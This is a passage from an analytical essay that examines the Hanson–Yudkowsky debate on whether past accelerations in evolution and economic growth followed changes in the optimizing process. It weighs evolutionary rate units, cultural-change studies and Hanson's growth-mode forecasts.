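Hanson compared eras by how quickly populations and economies grew. Rough estimates of growth exist for most of human history, and no other measure covers as much of it. In *Observing Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky objects that a better design need not increase the number of copies. He imagines a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy per day but hunts 20% better, and it displaces the old kind. But prey that could feed 1,000 of the old wolves can feed only about 909 of the new ones, so the population falls by about 9% even though the design has improved.

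Better weapons may reduce the number of people or leave it unchanged. A new machine may cut a firm's production costs by 30%, but if competition forces the firm to pass the whole saving on to customers, its profits don't rise. Growth can also happen without any new design, as when a few wet years double the number of rabbits.

Complexity is no better a measure of progress. Yudkowsky borrows the example of the liver fluke from the biologist George Williams. This parasite swims to a snail and burrows in, passes through several more forms, moves to a blade of grass, and becomes an adult inside a sheep. If the number of life stages measured progress, the fluke would be far more advanced than the sheep.

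Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed some other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that whether he did depended on how much weight he put on them. Forecasting the doubling time of the next economy would require a close fit to the data, but a coarse question might not. That is reasonable if the eras differ enormously. But checking the claim that everything went faster after each change of optimizer still requires some measure of speed.

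### Replacement time

Yudkowsky himself measures the speed of natural selection by the time a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after selection pressures shift. For the wolves, this would be the time the better hunters took to displace the others, regardless of how many wolves there were at the end.

Replacement time also depends on the strength of selection. If a harsher climate makes a mutation ten times as advantageous, the mutation spreads about ten times as fast, even though mutation, reproduction and selection work the same way. Replacement time is therefore a fair way to compare optimizers only when selection is about equally strong in both cases, as it can be in a laboratory.

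Replacement time also leaves out how many replacements are happening at once. It may be the same in a population where ten useful mutations are spreading together as in one where a single mutation is spreading. Some of the largest innovations, such as the first eyes, also had little to replace.

For culture, the nearest equivalent is how fast topics or products displace one another. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) tracked the popularity of cultural items over several decades and found that its rises and falls had become steeper and closer together. They explain this with a model in which people produce and consume more content, so each topic uses up the available attention sooner. Turnover can therefore speed up even if the new topics are no better than the old ones.

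### Darwins and haldanes

Biologists who study fossils usually cannot see one gene variant replace another, but they can measure bones. The darwin, a unit proposed by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, expresses how fast a measurement changes in proportion to its size. One darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.718, per million years:

rate in darwins = difference between the natural logarithms of the two sizes ÷ time in millions of years

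If a tool's average length grows by 10% in a century, the natural logarithm of that length rises by 0.0953 in 0.0001 million years, a rate of about 950 darwins.

One haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. Suppose the tools averaged 100 millimetres at first, with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. Growth of 10% in a century is then one standard deviation in five generations of 20 years, or 0.2 haldanes. If the tools had varied less, with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, the same growth would be 0.4 haldanes.

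Real animals usually change much more slowly than this over long periods. *Size Reduction in Early European Domestic Cattle* estimates that Neolithic cattle shrank by 0.0028 standard deviations per generation (0.0028 haldanes). At seven years per generation, that is about one and a half standard deviations in 3,700 years.

Both units measure change, whether or not anything improves. If a tool gets 10% longer, the rate is the same whether the tool became better or worse, and if it gets 10% shorter, only the sign differs. Both units also require a trait that exists at the start and at the end, so they can measure change in the length of arrowheads but cannot give a rate for the invention of the bow.

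### Why short spans look faster

Rates of change measured over short spans look faster than rates measured over long ones, which is called the interval effect. If an archaeologist compares blades made a century apart and finds a 10% difference in length, the rate is 950 darwins. If the blades were made 10,000 years apart and differ by the same 10%, the rate is only 9.5 darwins, even though toolmaking may have been equally changeable throughout. Real blades vary around a size that works, so a rate of 950 darwins cannot last long. A 10-centimetre blade that kept growing by 10% per century would be nearly 1.4 kilometres long after 10,000 years.

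Evolution measured over a long span tends to look slower than evolution measured over a short one, for several reasons. Over a long span, increases and decreases cancel out, and many traits stay within limits because extreme values don't work. Selection can also slow down. *How fast is fisheries-induced evolution?* explains that a population with plenty of genetic variation responds quickly at first, then more slowly as selection uses up the variation. The effect appears in genes as well as in body measurements. *Time dependency of foamy virus evolutionary rate estimates* describes it in the genes of viruses, bacteria and animals.

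Error alone can also produce it. O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, point out that a measured rate has two parts:

measured rate = (true change ÷ time) + (error ÷ time)

The true change in a bone's size usually grows with the time interval, but the measurement error does not. A 2% error in size adds about 20,000 darwins to a rate measured over one year, but only 0.02 darwins to a rate measured over a million years.

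To see how much this matters, they took five biological datasets on body size, DNA, the formation of species and extinction. They split every rate into an amount of change and a length of time, shuffled the amounts at random, and calculated the rates again. Shuffling destroys any real connection between change and time, yet the curves hardly changed. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations of body size, a model fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates. When they fitted the model to shuffled data, it still explained 85.6% of the variation in the real rates.

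Change tends to look faster when it is measured over shorter intervals, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for accelerations in history. Recent periods have left more evidence with more precise dates, so researchers can compare recent objects over decades but ancient ones only over millennia. The recent past will therefore seem faster even if nothing has sped up. The precedents for an intelligence explosion have the same weakness, since the time between successive events shrinks from hundreds of millions of years to a few centuries.

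Hansen and colleagues regard ordinary rates as meaningless over spans too short for new species to form, because the amount of change often has no relation to the time elapsed. For longer spans, they recommend measuring the variance of change per unit of time. If a trait wanders at random, it typically ends up only twice as far from its starting point after four times as long, so its rate in darwins falls by half. The variance is based on squared distances, so it is four times as large, and variance per unit of time stays constant. However, this method needs much larger samples.

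Estimated rates also depend on the dates used, so one safeguard is to repeat the calculation with rival timescales. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* (2026) does this for early animals and finds that body form changed fastest close to the start of the Cambrian on all three timescales tested.

### Arrowheads against animals

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) is the most direct comparison of genetic and cultural change. It compares 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates of change in the bodies of wild and fossil animals. The artefacts are mostly from North America, and the measurements include the widths of stone points, the thickness of pots, the bores of clay pipes and the lengths of houses. All the rates are in darwins, because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations and it is unclear what counts as a generation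 for an artefact.

The raw averages were 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, but these combine rates measured over very different spans of time. Perreault fitted a line for each group relating the rate to the span. In both groups the rate fell as the span grew, so artefacts show the interval effect too. On his line for artefacts, shortening the span from 10,000 years to 100 makes the rate about 16 times as high. He concludes that this at least partly explains why human technology seems to change faster in more recent periods.

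With the spans matched, artefacts still changed faster:

| Span | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artefacts | Speed of artefacts relative to animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% | Equal |
| 1 year | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% | 5.7 times |

The one-year result is weak evidence, because measurement errors of a percent or two could explain most of the change in both groups. The thousand-year result is much harder to attribute to error. It suggests that cultural changes tend to add up, while biological ones tend to cancel out or stop.

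Perreault also calculated rates per generation, using 20 years for humans and leaving out fossil animals, whose generation times are uncertain. Cultural change was faster over every time span. So people can change their tools as quickly as short-lived animals change their bodies, while keeping the long childhoods and large brains that slow their genetic evolution.

The true gap could be larger or smaller than he found. When artefacts in one place change abruptly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the inhabitants changed their habits or other people moved in, so his sample may leave out the fastest cultural changes. Some short-term changes in animals may be individuals' responses to food or temperature, with no genetic change, which would make biological evolution look faster than it is over short spans.

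A sixfold difference over a thousand years seems surprisingly small if culture began a new epoch, but it doesn't measure how much faster culture produces improvements. Perreault didn't try to separate useful changes from changes in fashion, and the size of a pot is little indication of how good its design is. He also doubts whether his results extend to institutions or information technology. They are still good evidence that culture changes faster than bodies.

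### Pop songs and finches

Lambert and colleagues (2020) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes their data:

- 17,094 songs that entered the American Billboard Hot 100 from 1960 to 2010
- 2,210 car models sold in the United States from 1950 to 2010
- 2,203 American, Irish and English novels published from 1840 to 1890
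- 170,577 clinical articles published in the *British Medical Journal* from 1960 to 2008

The team tracked traits such as loud guitars, engine power and how often novels dealt with grief. They found that these traits generally changed no faster than those of the animals they chose for comparison, which included Darwin's finches, moths and a snail. According to ZME Science, about a quarter of the cultural traits tended to return to an average value. Armand Leroi, an evolutionary biologist on the team, suggests that audiences like what is familiar, so guitar rock goes out of fashion and then comes back.

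Both studies can be right, partly because they used different animals. Biologists had studied these moths and finches because they hoped to see them evolve within decades, and the team treats their rates of change as close to the fastest possible for animals. Perreault's sample was much broader. On his fitted lines, artefacts change about three times as fast as typical animals over 50 years, so they could easily match the fastest-evolving animals.

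The other difference is generation time. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that the animals in the newer study have generations of about a year. Suppose a song trait and a moth trait both shift by a tenth of a standard deviation per year. If human bodies evolved at the moths' rate per generation, the same shift would take them one generation, or about 20 years, so the songs would be changing about 20 times as fast. Leroi agrees that even the slowest cultural objects change faster than human biology, but he thinks the comparison with moths is fair. A song can influence new songs within about a year, so he considers a year a reasonable generation for pop music.

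Whether to measure change per year or per generation depends on the question. Judging how much culture helped humans adapt requires Perreault's comparison with a species that breeds as slowly as we do. But Yudkowsky's argument is about how much improvement happens in a given time, so calendar years are more relevant to it, and by that measure some animals evolve as fast as pop music changes.

The newer study also leaves out computers and mobile phones, which most people would say change fast, because the team could not get suitable data on them. Leroi expects that including them would have changed the result.

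Even for songs, the answer depends on what one measures. Leroi also worked on an earlier study of the same charts, *The evolution of popular music* (Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues, 2015), which found that pop changed continuously but especially fast at certain times. In *You say you found a revolution*, Underwood, Long and colleagues examine the earlier study's claim that change sped up sixfold during brief periods, and ask whether the stylistic distance between songs is what people mean by cultural change.

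### Counting bits across eras

Bits measure how rare a good design is, whatever it is made of, which seems to avoid these problems, but comparing rates in bits still requires choosing a unit of time. At one bit per generation, a microbe that divides once a day gains 365 bits a year, while a mammal with 20-year generations gains 0.05, which is 7,300 times less. A gain in bits also does not measure how quickly a particular design spreads. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (de Vladar and Barton, 2011) notes that, without recombination, the information gained when a gene variant takes over does not depend on how strong selection was. A variant that takes over in 200 generations therefore adds as much information as one that takes 2,000.

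The main difficulty is counting the bits. An obvious method is to find every position in a genome where selection now removes changes, and count two bits for each. In Peck and Waxman's calculation for humans, selection protects at least 7% of a genome of about 700 megabytes, which gives 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 books.

They then show how badly this method can fail, using the two extreme cases from the section on sex. In both, evolution stops only when any single change would make the genome worse. Selection then protects all 5 million positions, so the method gives 10 million bits in both cases. This estimate is reasonable if each position affects fitness independently. But if every position affects how all the others work, selection has changed only about one position in 300,000.

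In the second case, the method's count of 10 million bits is far too high. The final genome is fitter than all of the 15 million genomes that differ from it by one base. When fitness varies at random from one genome to the next, such a genome is typically among the best one in 15 million or so, which by a rough calculation is about 24 bits.

Real genomes lie between these extremes, but biologists don't know exactly where. A protected position is therefore evidence that changing it would do harm now, but not that selection established the current base.

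Peck and Waxman propose a different measure, reproductive information. It assigns every possible type of organism a code of zeros and ones, with the shortest codes going to the fittest types. If the organisms that exist tend to be fit, their codes will be shorter than if the codes had been assigned at random. Reproductive information is the average number of digits saved. They prove that it is always within four bits of Yudkowsky's measure of optimization when that measure ranks organisms by reproductive success.

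Measuring reproductive information for whole genomes would require ranking more possible genomes than anyone could test. Peck and Waxman therefore suggest using visible traits, which would also let researchers apply the measure to groups of organisms. If a biologist sorts birds into 64 types by beak and leg size, and the observed type is one of the two fittest, the measure gives five bits. But 64 types can never give more than six bits, however well adapted the bird is. So totals from different studies are comparable only if the researchers divide the possibilities in equivalent ways.

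Measuring how much information someone has added is especially hard for inventions. An engineer who picks the best of 16 arrangements of existing gears has contributed four bits. If the alternatives include every possible arrangement of the metal, the count becomes enormous, but the people who invented gears and learned to smelt iron contributed most of those bits. The length of a design isn't a good measure either, because a file of random characters can be as long as a working program.

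### One measure for genes, culture and software

Budd and Mann (2025), in *Evolutionary Tempo, Supertaxa, and Living Fossils*, model a single variable, tempo, that controls how fast genes change, how fast bodies change and how often lineages split. Tempo varies randomly over time, and it changes faster in faster lineages. The model predicts that a few very large groups will dominate life at any time, and that most of these will have had explosive beginnings. A burst of change can therefore come from random variation in tempo, without a new kind of optimizer.

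*Evolutionary Footprint* (2026), by contrast, proposes an indicator for comparing very different species that deliberately keeps time separate from the amount of change. It sorts cases into those that took fewer than five generations, five to 20, or more than 20. This avoids some of the false precision of a single rate, but it also means there is no single rate to compare. Neither proposal is designed for culture or software.

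The darwin can measure changes in technical performance. By Allen's figures, the coal that steam engines used per unit of work fell at about 22,000 darwins between 1727 and 1847. Perreault's trend line for artefacts gives about 1,200 darwins over 120 years, so the engines changed roughly 18 times as fast as a typical pot or arrowhead. The fall in coal use also shows that the engines got better, which a change in a pot's width would not show about the pot. But this compares a technology chosen for its success with an average of many artefacts, and burning less coal is a different kind of change from growing a longer beak.

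These units work even less well for software. A program whose running time halves in a year has changed at about 690,000 darwins, but a program that can do something for the first time has no earlier value to compare with. A rate in haldanes is undefined when all copies of a program are identical, because the standard deviation is zero. Replacement time is easier to apply. It is how long a gene variant, a way of making pots or a new version of a program takes to displace the old one. But a company can decide to replace a program on millions of machines in a day, even with a worse version, so a short replacement time doesn't show that the new version is better.

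A single number is therefore unlikely to rank genes, culture and software reliably by speed, although very large differences may show up on several measures at once. The effect of changing the optimizer is easier to test within one case, by measuring the same trait over equal periods before and after the change. Cooper could make this kind of comparison because he kept bacteria with and without recombination under the same conditions. Historical cases often lack such a baseline. Steam engines grew out of 17th-century experiments on air pressure, so nobody can measure how fast they were improving before science.

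## Whether the big accelerations followed changes in the optimizer

Nobody can rerun history without science, but a rougher test is to list the biggest accelerations and look at what came before them. Hanson tried this in June 2008, in "Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism".

### Hanson's test

Hanson took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by how much they speed up growth in capability, from most to least:

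1. A new dominant optimizer: natural selection, then brains with culture, then an AI with fully general intelligence.
2. An improvement to the protected level of an existing optimizer, such as cells, sex, writing or science.
3. An object-level invention that opens the way to others.

He complained that Yudkowsky gave no theoretical argument for this ranking, but he thought it implied that growth should have sped up most when natural selection began and when human culture began. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought much smaller increases, and other inventions smaller ones still.

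For early life, Hanson used five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like bacteria (3.5 billion), single-celled eukaryotes (1.8 billion), sexual eukaryotes (1.1 billion) and animals (0.6 billion). Perhaps two of them, cells and sex, belong to the second tier, and none belongs to the first. He added that the beginning of human culture is far less noticeable in the fossils than any of the five. Because the record is poor, he concluded only that it doesn't strongly support the ranking.

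Five fossil dates may not support even that conclusion. Natural selection began before there were cells, and the first self-copying molecules left no fossils, so its start could not have been on the list. One reader objected that large mammals vanished from North America at roughly the time people arrived, which is a noticeable change.

The list may also count one event as two. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes, which already reproduced sexually, may have lived hundreds of millions of years before or after the oldest eukaryote-like fossils. If it lived before them, sex already existed by the time of Hanson's third event. The same paper suggests that new kinds of life appeared when the planet's surface became habitable for them, in which case the dates reflect geology more than how well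 evolution searched.

Hanson thought the recent evidence was clearer. Growth sped up by a similar factor in each of the last three big transitions, which were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, although the ranking implies that the arrival of humans should have brought by far the largest speedup.

Hanson also thought the causes in the ranking were wrong. He argued that few people could write, and that what they wrote did little for farming. He thought farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He could have made a stronger case, because he accepted that writing and farming arrived at roughly the same time, but writing came about 6,000 years later. He also doubted that scientific thinking explained industry, since it had appeared in many times and places without being much use. He guessed that the key was networks of science-like specialists,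 which only a large and dense economy could support.

He inferred from this that an AI able to change its own meta level might lack the wisdom to do so usefully, so the ability alone might not bring one of the most dramatic transitions.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky felt that Hanson had over-interpreted him. Farming hadn't occurred to him when he was thinking of major innovations. Asked to fit it in, he said that people with language and foresight worked out that sowing seeds pays off six months later, a discovery with no direct significance for optimization. In his account, some regions then supported a hundred times as many people, who were worse fed and perhaps thought slightly worse. Later, tax collectors took the surplus crops, which led to governments, cities and specialists, and people in the cities invented writing. So he agreed with Hanson that farming led to writing and not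 the reverse.

He gave a fuller answer in November, in "Observing Optimization". It had not occurred to him to derive predictions like Hanson's, partly because he thought growth rates were the wrong measure. He expected sex to raise the amount of genetic information a species can maintain, and perhaps to shorten replacement times, but it is difficult to predict from this what the fossil record should show. For instance, faster adaptation might produce more species, but interbreeding also keeps a population from splitting.

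Apparent bursts of evolutionary change can also be misleading. Yudkowsky recalled an argument that the Cambrian explosion, when the main animal groups separated, looks unusually creative only in hindsight, because the groups were much more alike then than their descendants are now.

In *Life's Story Continues* he added that changes to the meta level are rare, so object-level innovations that lead to other innovations should make up most of the record. That fits his denial that an innovation's impact is proportional to how "meta" it is. Hanson agreed that meta innovations may be bigger on average, but said that other things, such as how much new search space an innovation opens up, also help predict its effect.

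The replies are that growth is the wrong measure, that fossils are hard to interpret, and that the theory allows a large acceleration without a change of optimizer. Each is reasonable, but together they leave very little evidence that could count against the theory.

Hanson had already asked in June why anyone should worry that a future change to the meta level will cause a speedup if past speedups had no connection with such changes.

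### How much the retort leaves standing

Hanson tests how many accelerations followed a change of optimizer, whereas Yudkowsky's premise is that changes of optimizer were followed by acceleration. Even if every change of optimizer led to an acceleration, most accelerations could have had other causes. Suppose history contained four changes of optimizer and 400 major object-level inventions, and that all four changes and 16 of the inventions led to accelerations. Only a fifth of the accelerations would then follow a change of optimizer, yet such a change would be 25 times as likely as an invention to lead to an acceleration.

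The retort would succeed if changes of optimizer were no more likely than other innovations to speed things up. Showing that most accelerations had other causes would not be enough. To test this, we need a list of optimizer changes that includes those with no visible effect.

Yudkowsky also had a fallback argument. He summed up his thesis as "If this is the picture without recursion, just imagine" what happens with recursion. This argument doesn't need past speedups to have followed changes to the meta level, but history gives it little support either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which surveys routes from human-level to superhuman AI, says that recursive improvement has no historical precedent that forecasters could fit a model to, and allows for anything from explosive growth to an early levelling-off.

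Hanson's later work weakens his own retort. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), he credits increases in the rate of innovation to "meta-innovation", meaning changes in how we try new things and spread the better versions. The four large cases he counts are natural selection, culture, farming and industry. He thinks farming plausibly sped up growth by joining scattered groups into one network of travel, trade and conquest. He is least sure about industry, but his guess is that growth sped up because long-distance networks of experts shared techniques through mathematics and Latin.

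On this view, the big accelerations followed changes in the process of improvement, but mostly not the ones Yudkowsky names. Hanson says that sex, language and writing did not seem to change the growth rate at the time, though they may have been necessary for what came later.

### The cases side by side

The growth figures for culture, farming and industry in this table come from doubling times in Hanson's 2022 post. By his estimates, the largest brains on Earth doubled every 30 million years, the human population doubled every 250,000 years once it had culture and every 1,000 years after farming, and the industrial economy doubled every 15 years.

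| Case | What changed | Did the optimizer change? | Measured speedup | Delay before it showed | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Good designs persist and build up | It was the first optimizer | No earlier rate to compare | Unknown | None |
| Cells, DNA and repair | Genes share a fate; copying errors fall | Yes for copying; disputed for cells | None, but repair allows genomes 100 to 1,000 times as long | Unknown | More good designs within reach |
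| Sex | Two parents' genes mix | Yes | Up to a third more fitness gained in bacteria | None in the laboratory; over 400 million years before animals | Oxygen, multicellular bodies |
| Learning in brains | Search within one lifetime | A second optimizer, but its results die with the animal | Five of eight beak measures evolve 25% to 88% faster with twice the brain mass | Unknown | Body size |
| Cumulative culture | Skills outlast their inventors | Yes | Artefacts change 5.7 times as fast as animals over 1,000 years; growth 120 times as fast | Up to 215,000 years | Population, contact, climate |
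| Farming | More food and people | Little at first | Growth 250 times as fast | Unclear | More people searching in the same way |
| Writing | Records outlast memory | Yes | None found | Over 4,500 years before 6% of English adults could sign their names | Towns and trade |
| Science | Experiments, measurement, publication | Yes | At most 2.5 times faster productivity growth, or 5 times if it also gets credit for coal | Over 120 years after Newton | Wages, coal, artisans |
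| Industry | Coal, machines, professional inventors | Partly | Growth 67 times as fast | About 90 years after Newcomen's engine | Wages and coal |

On Hanson's figures, farming brought the largest measurable acceleration, although the case that it changed the optimizer is one of the weakest. That counts against Yudkowsky's view if growth is a fair measure. But the last two rows show that the size of a speedup depends heavily on how it is measured. Industry looks like a 67-fold speedup when we compare doubling times across whole eras, but at most a fivefold one when we compare English productivity growth before and after 1810. The 120-fold figure for culture is even less reliable, because it divides a doubling time for brain size by one for population.

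Most of the clear changes in the optimizer made it easier to keep or spread good designs. Repair enzymes did this for genes, and culture, writing and publication did it for ideas. Hanson noticed the same pattern in his four cases, and expects the next big speedup to come from a better way of spreading innovations. Sex fits less well, since its main effect is to make new combinations. The only controlled measurement, which is for sex, shows a modest effect that appeared quickly. The large effects all come from history, where many other things were changing too, so the evidence for them is weaker.

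Long delays also follow innovations that don't change the optimizer. *Approaches to Macroevolution* reports that warm-bloodedness and elaborate gene networks existed long before the groups that had them became diverse or dominant. The same new trait can precede a burst of new species in one group but not in another, and some bursts follow no recognizable new trait.

To test whether a trait caused such a burst, biologists look for a correlation between the trait and the rate at which lineages multiply. *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera*, a study of the group that includes bees, ants and wasps, explains that a long lag can hide this correlation and that a trait that evolved only once gives researchers too little to compare. Both problems would also affect a test of human language.

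### Deciding after the fact

With so few cases, the result of Hanson's test depends on what counts as a change of optimizer, and Yudkowsky's answer shifted. In June he listed cells, DNA and sex as exceptions to the rule that genes do not improve natural selection. In November, after Hanson had used the list to make predictions, Yudkowsky said that whether to count cells was a matter of taste, and wondered about a looser rule that would count DNA because it reshaped the search so drastically.

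This need not be dishonest, since he was working the ideas out in public, but it changes how many of Hanson's five fossil events count. If a change has to alter the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, only sex counts. Under the June list, two do. Under the rule he considered for DNA, three should, because animals would also qualify. He thought they opened up a huge new region of designs.

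Single-celled eukaryotes can easily count as a fourth case. Yudkowsky dismissed them with "Meh, so what", but a reader answered that mitochondria, which supply these cells with energy, had made much larger genomes possible and so widened the search. The count can therefore rise from one in five to four in five without any new fossil evidence.

Yudkowsky wrote that the power of changes in the optimizer is visible in the way biologists organize the history of life around them. But biologists choose events for their lists partly because so much followed from them, so it is no surprise that much did. They also disagree about which events to include. *Early evolution without a tree of life* compares three lists. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry include sex and human societies, Nick Lane includes sex, sight and death, and Eugene Koonin includes viruses and protein folds but leaves out sex. All three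 include the eukaryotes, which Yudkowsky dismissed.

Hanson's later approach has the same weakness. He recognizes a large meta-innovation by the jump in growth and then looks for a cause, so he could hardly find a jump without a cause.

### A test that ignores the outcome

A better test would depend only on how a change works. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* classifies brains this way, by how information moves through them, and warns against picking out changes because they seem striking to humans. Signals in a nematode worm mostly run one way, from the senses to the muscles, while in a fruit fly they also loop back, so a signal can persist and serve as a short-term memory. A biologist can see this difference in the wiring without knowing what either animal's descendants later did.

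*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software. An AI system may revise its behaviour during one task, carry an update into later tasks, or change the procedures that generate, evaluate or accept future updates. An engineer could identify the third kind of change from the system's design, without measuring how fast the system improves.

Applying the same idea to the historical cases requires identifying the optimizer first, because a change in how an animal learns need not change natural selection. The test used earlier for the major transitions covers how variants arise, how they are copied and what selection acts on. Here it needs two more conditions. The innovation must affect variants unrelated to itself, and this effect can't depend on a change in the number of searchers. An eye fails the test because a mutation in a liver gene spreads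 by the same rules whether or not the animal can see, while a repair enzyme passes because it reduces copying errors in the liver gene too.

Three of Hanson's five fossil events count as changes in the optimizer. DNA counts because it is copied accurately, and cells count because the genes inside a cell survive or die together. Mitochondria don't count, because the extra energy they supply is a resource. Animals are a less clear case, but they count because in most of them only mutations in the cells that produce eggs and sperm reach the next generation, which changes which variants can last. Apart from this, their controlled specialization seemed to be little more than a source of new designs.

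Sowing seeds does not count as a change in the optimizer, because it does not affect how people learn to build a boat. Writing, full-time specialists and scientific publication do count. Hanson's networks of experts also count, so if he is right about industry, that acceleration followed a change in the optimizer. His trade networks are harder to classify. They count if they changed whom people copied, but not if they only added more people to the search.

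Anyone who knows the history will be tempted to skew these judgements. One safeguard would be to give judges a description of each mechanism, with names and dates removed, and record their answers before comparing them with a measure of pace. The judges would also need to assess inventions that were not followed by an acceleration, or the list would again contain only successes.

Sex, language and writing all count as changes in the optimizer, but Hanson says they had no visible effect on growth at the time. If he is right, growth does not always speed up soon after the optimizer changes. Yudkowsky can still argue that growth is the wrong measure, and he has laboratory evidence that sex speeds up adaptation. Nobody has a comparable measurement for language or writing.

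## Whether a handful of cases can support a law

Hanson also used the sizes of past accelerations to forecast the next one. If each new way of growing has sped up growth by a similar factor, perhaps the next one will too. That would be a law of sorts, but it would rest on two or three cases, and the evidence for the older ones is poor.

### Hanson's growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which output or population grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted three of them to world output over the last two million years. He revised the figures in May 2000:

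| What grew | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speedup over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Foraging economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

For the top row, Hanson combined two trends in the fossil record instead of measuring output: the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. He included brains because he thought an economy like ours could not arise until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain.

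If the next speedup matches one of these three, the new economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". In the abstract of a later version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days instead of years.

His dates for the change were much less precise. Output grew roughly 480-fold under foraging and 190-fold under farming, and by 2000 it had already grown by more than either factor under industry. If the industrial mode had ended after as much growth as one of the earlier modes, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave dates from 2067 to 2120.

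The industrial figure of 6.3 years is an extrapolation. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and his model explains the difference by treating industry as a very gradual replacement for farming. The model implies that output should have doubled in about 13 years after 2000. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that the doubling took until 2019. Even with the growth that Hanson's data add for improvements in the quality and variety of goods, it took about 16 years.

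Hanson's sum of four exponential curves fits the data almost as well as the three-mode model, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. Its human doubling times are 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, so the big industrial jump becomes two smaller ones, of 15 times and 4 times. Its forecast for the next doubling time ranges from about three weeks to four years. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* starts from the same three eras but describes their growth rates only roughly, as under a hundredth of a percent, a fraction of a percent and single digits. It projects double-digit growth, with a doubling time in years.

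### How little the foraging figure rests on

Hanson estimated from genetic evidence that about 10,000 people were alive two million years ago. DeLong (1998), his main source for later periods, puts the population in 10,000 BC at about 4 million. These figures imply 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. Hanson's one estimate in between, half a million people around 750,000 BC, is close to what that rate would produce, so it seemed to confirm steady growth.

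Roodman traced that middle estimate to a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss and found that its figures for land area and population density multiply to 9.65 million. When he wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily assumed the paper contained an error, but it isn't clear which figure is wrong. If 9.65 million is right, the population more than halved before farming began, and foragers had no steady growth mode. The starting figure is doubtful too, because it comes from genetic estimates of how many ancestors living people had, and many other people may have been alive at the time.

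Archaeological evidence is a separate test of Hanson's growth model. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says the model implies that foragers' abilities grew smoothly, with no revolution in behaviour 50,000 years ago. He took McBrearty and Brooks's case for gradual change in Africa as support. Scerri and Will describe a patchier record, in which innovations came and went, and this fits the model less well. Hanson also says in the post that the transitions between growth modes were similarly sudden, but in his own fit to the data, farming took over sharply and industry very gradually.

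### A sample of two

Suppose we accept the doubling times anyway. Statisticians have a standard way to forecast one more value from a small sample. Because speedups multiply, we take their natural logarithms first:

95% range for the next logarithm = m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of past speedups, m is the average of their logarithms and s is the standard deviation of those logarithms. The multiplier t allows for the error in estimating the spread from a small sample. It is 12.7 for two cases and 4.3 for three.

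The two speedups within the human economy, 246 and 144, have natural logarithms of 5.51 and 4.97. Their average is 5.24 and their standard deviation is 0.38, which gives a range of 5.24 ± 5.89. The next speedup could therefore be anything from a factor of 0.5, which is a slowdown, to a factor of 68,000. The economy would then double somewhere between every 12 years and every 49 minutes.

The two speedups may be similar by luck, and they are not independent measurements, because both are calculated from the farming doubling time. An error in that time raises one speedup and lowers the other. If it had been 1,188 years instead of 909, both speedups would have been 189, and the formula would have given a single value instead of a range. Nobody knows ancient growth rates precisely enough to tell whether the doubling time was 909 or 1,188 years.

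The table shows how the answer changes with the cases and figures used:

| Speedups used | Middle estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | 189 | 0.5 to 68,000 |
| Those two, plus foraging over animal brains | 175 | 40 to 760 |
| Those two, plus foraging over hominin brains | 66 | 0.007 to 600,000 |
| Hanson's rounded 2022 figures, with animal brains | 126 | 5 to 3,400 |
| His four-curve model, with animal brains | 39 | 0.03 to 45,000 |

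Adding animal brains as a third case turns a useless forecast into a fairly tight one, with a doubling time between three days and eight weeks. Most of the improvement comes from the multiplier used to calculate the range, which falls by two-thirds when the number of cases goes from two to three, so any third speedup of about the right size would have narrowed the forecast in the same way.

It is doubtful that brains belong in the sample. The calculation divides a doubling time for brain tissue by a doubling time for people, and the largest animal of a period need not have had the largest brain for its size. We could just as well use the brains of human ancestors, which roughly tripled in size over three million years, doubling about every 1.8 million. The speedup from brain growth to foraging is then only a factor of 8, and the range of speedups is wider than it was with two cases. Hanson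 could reply that this growth overlapped with the foraging era and was not a separate mode. That is reasonable, but the forecast then depends on a judgement about one case.

All five ranges also assume that speedups are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Independence is doubtful because industry grew out of farming societies, and the data provide no evidence that a future speedup would come from the same distribution.

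### One smooth acceleration

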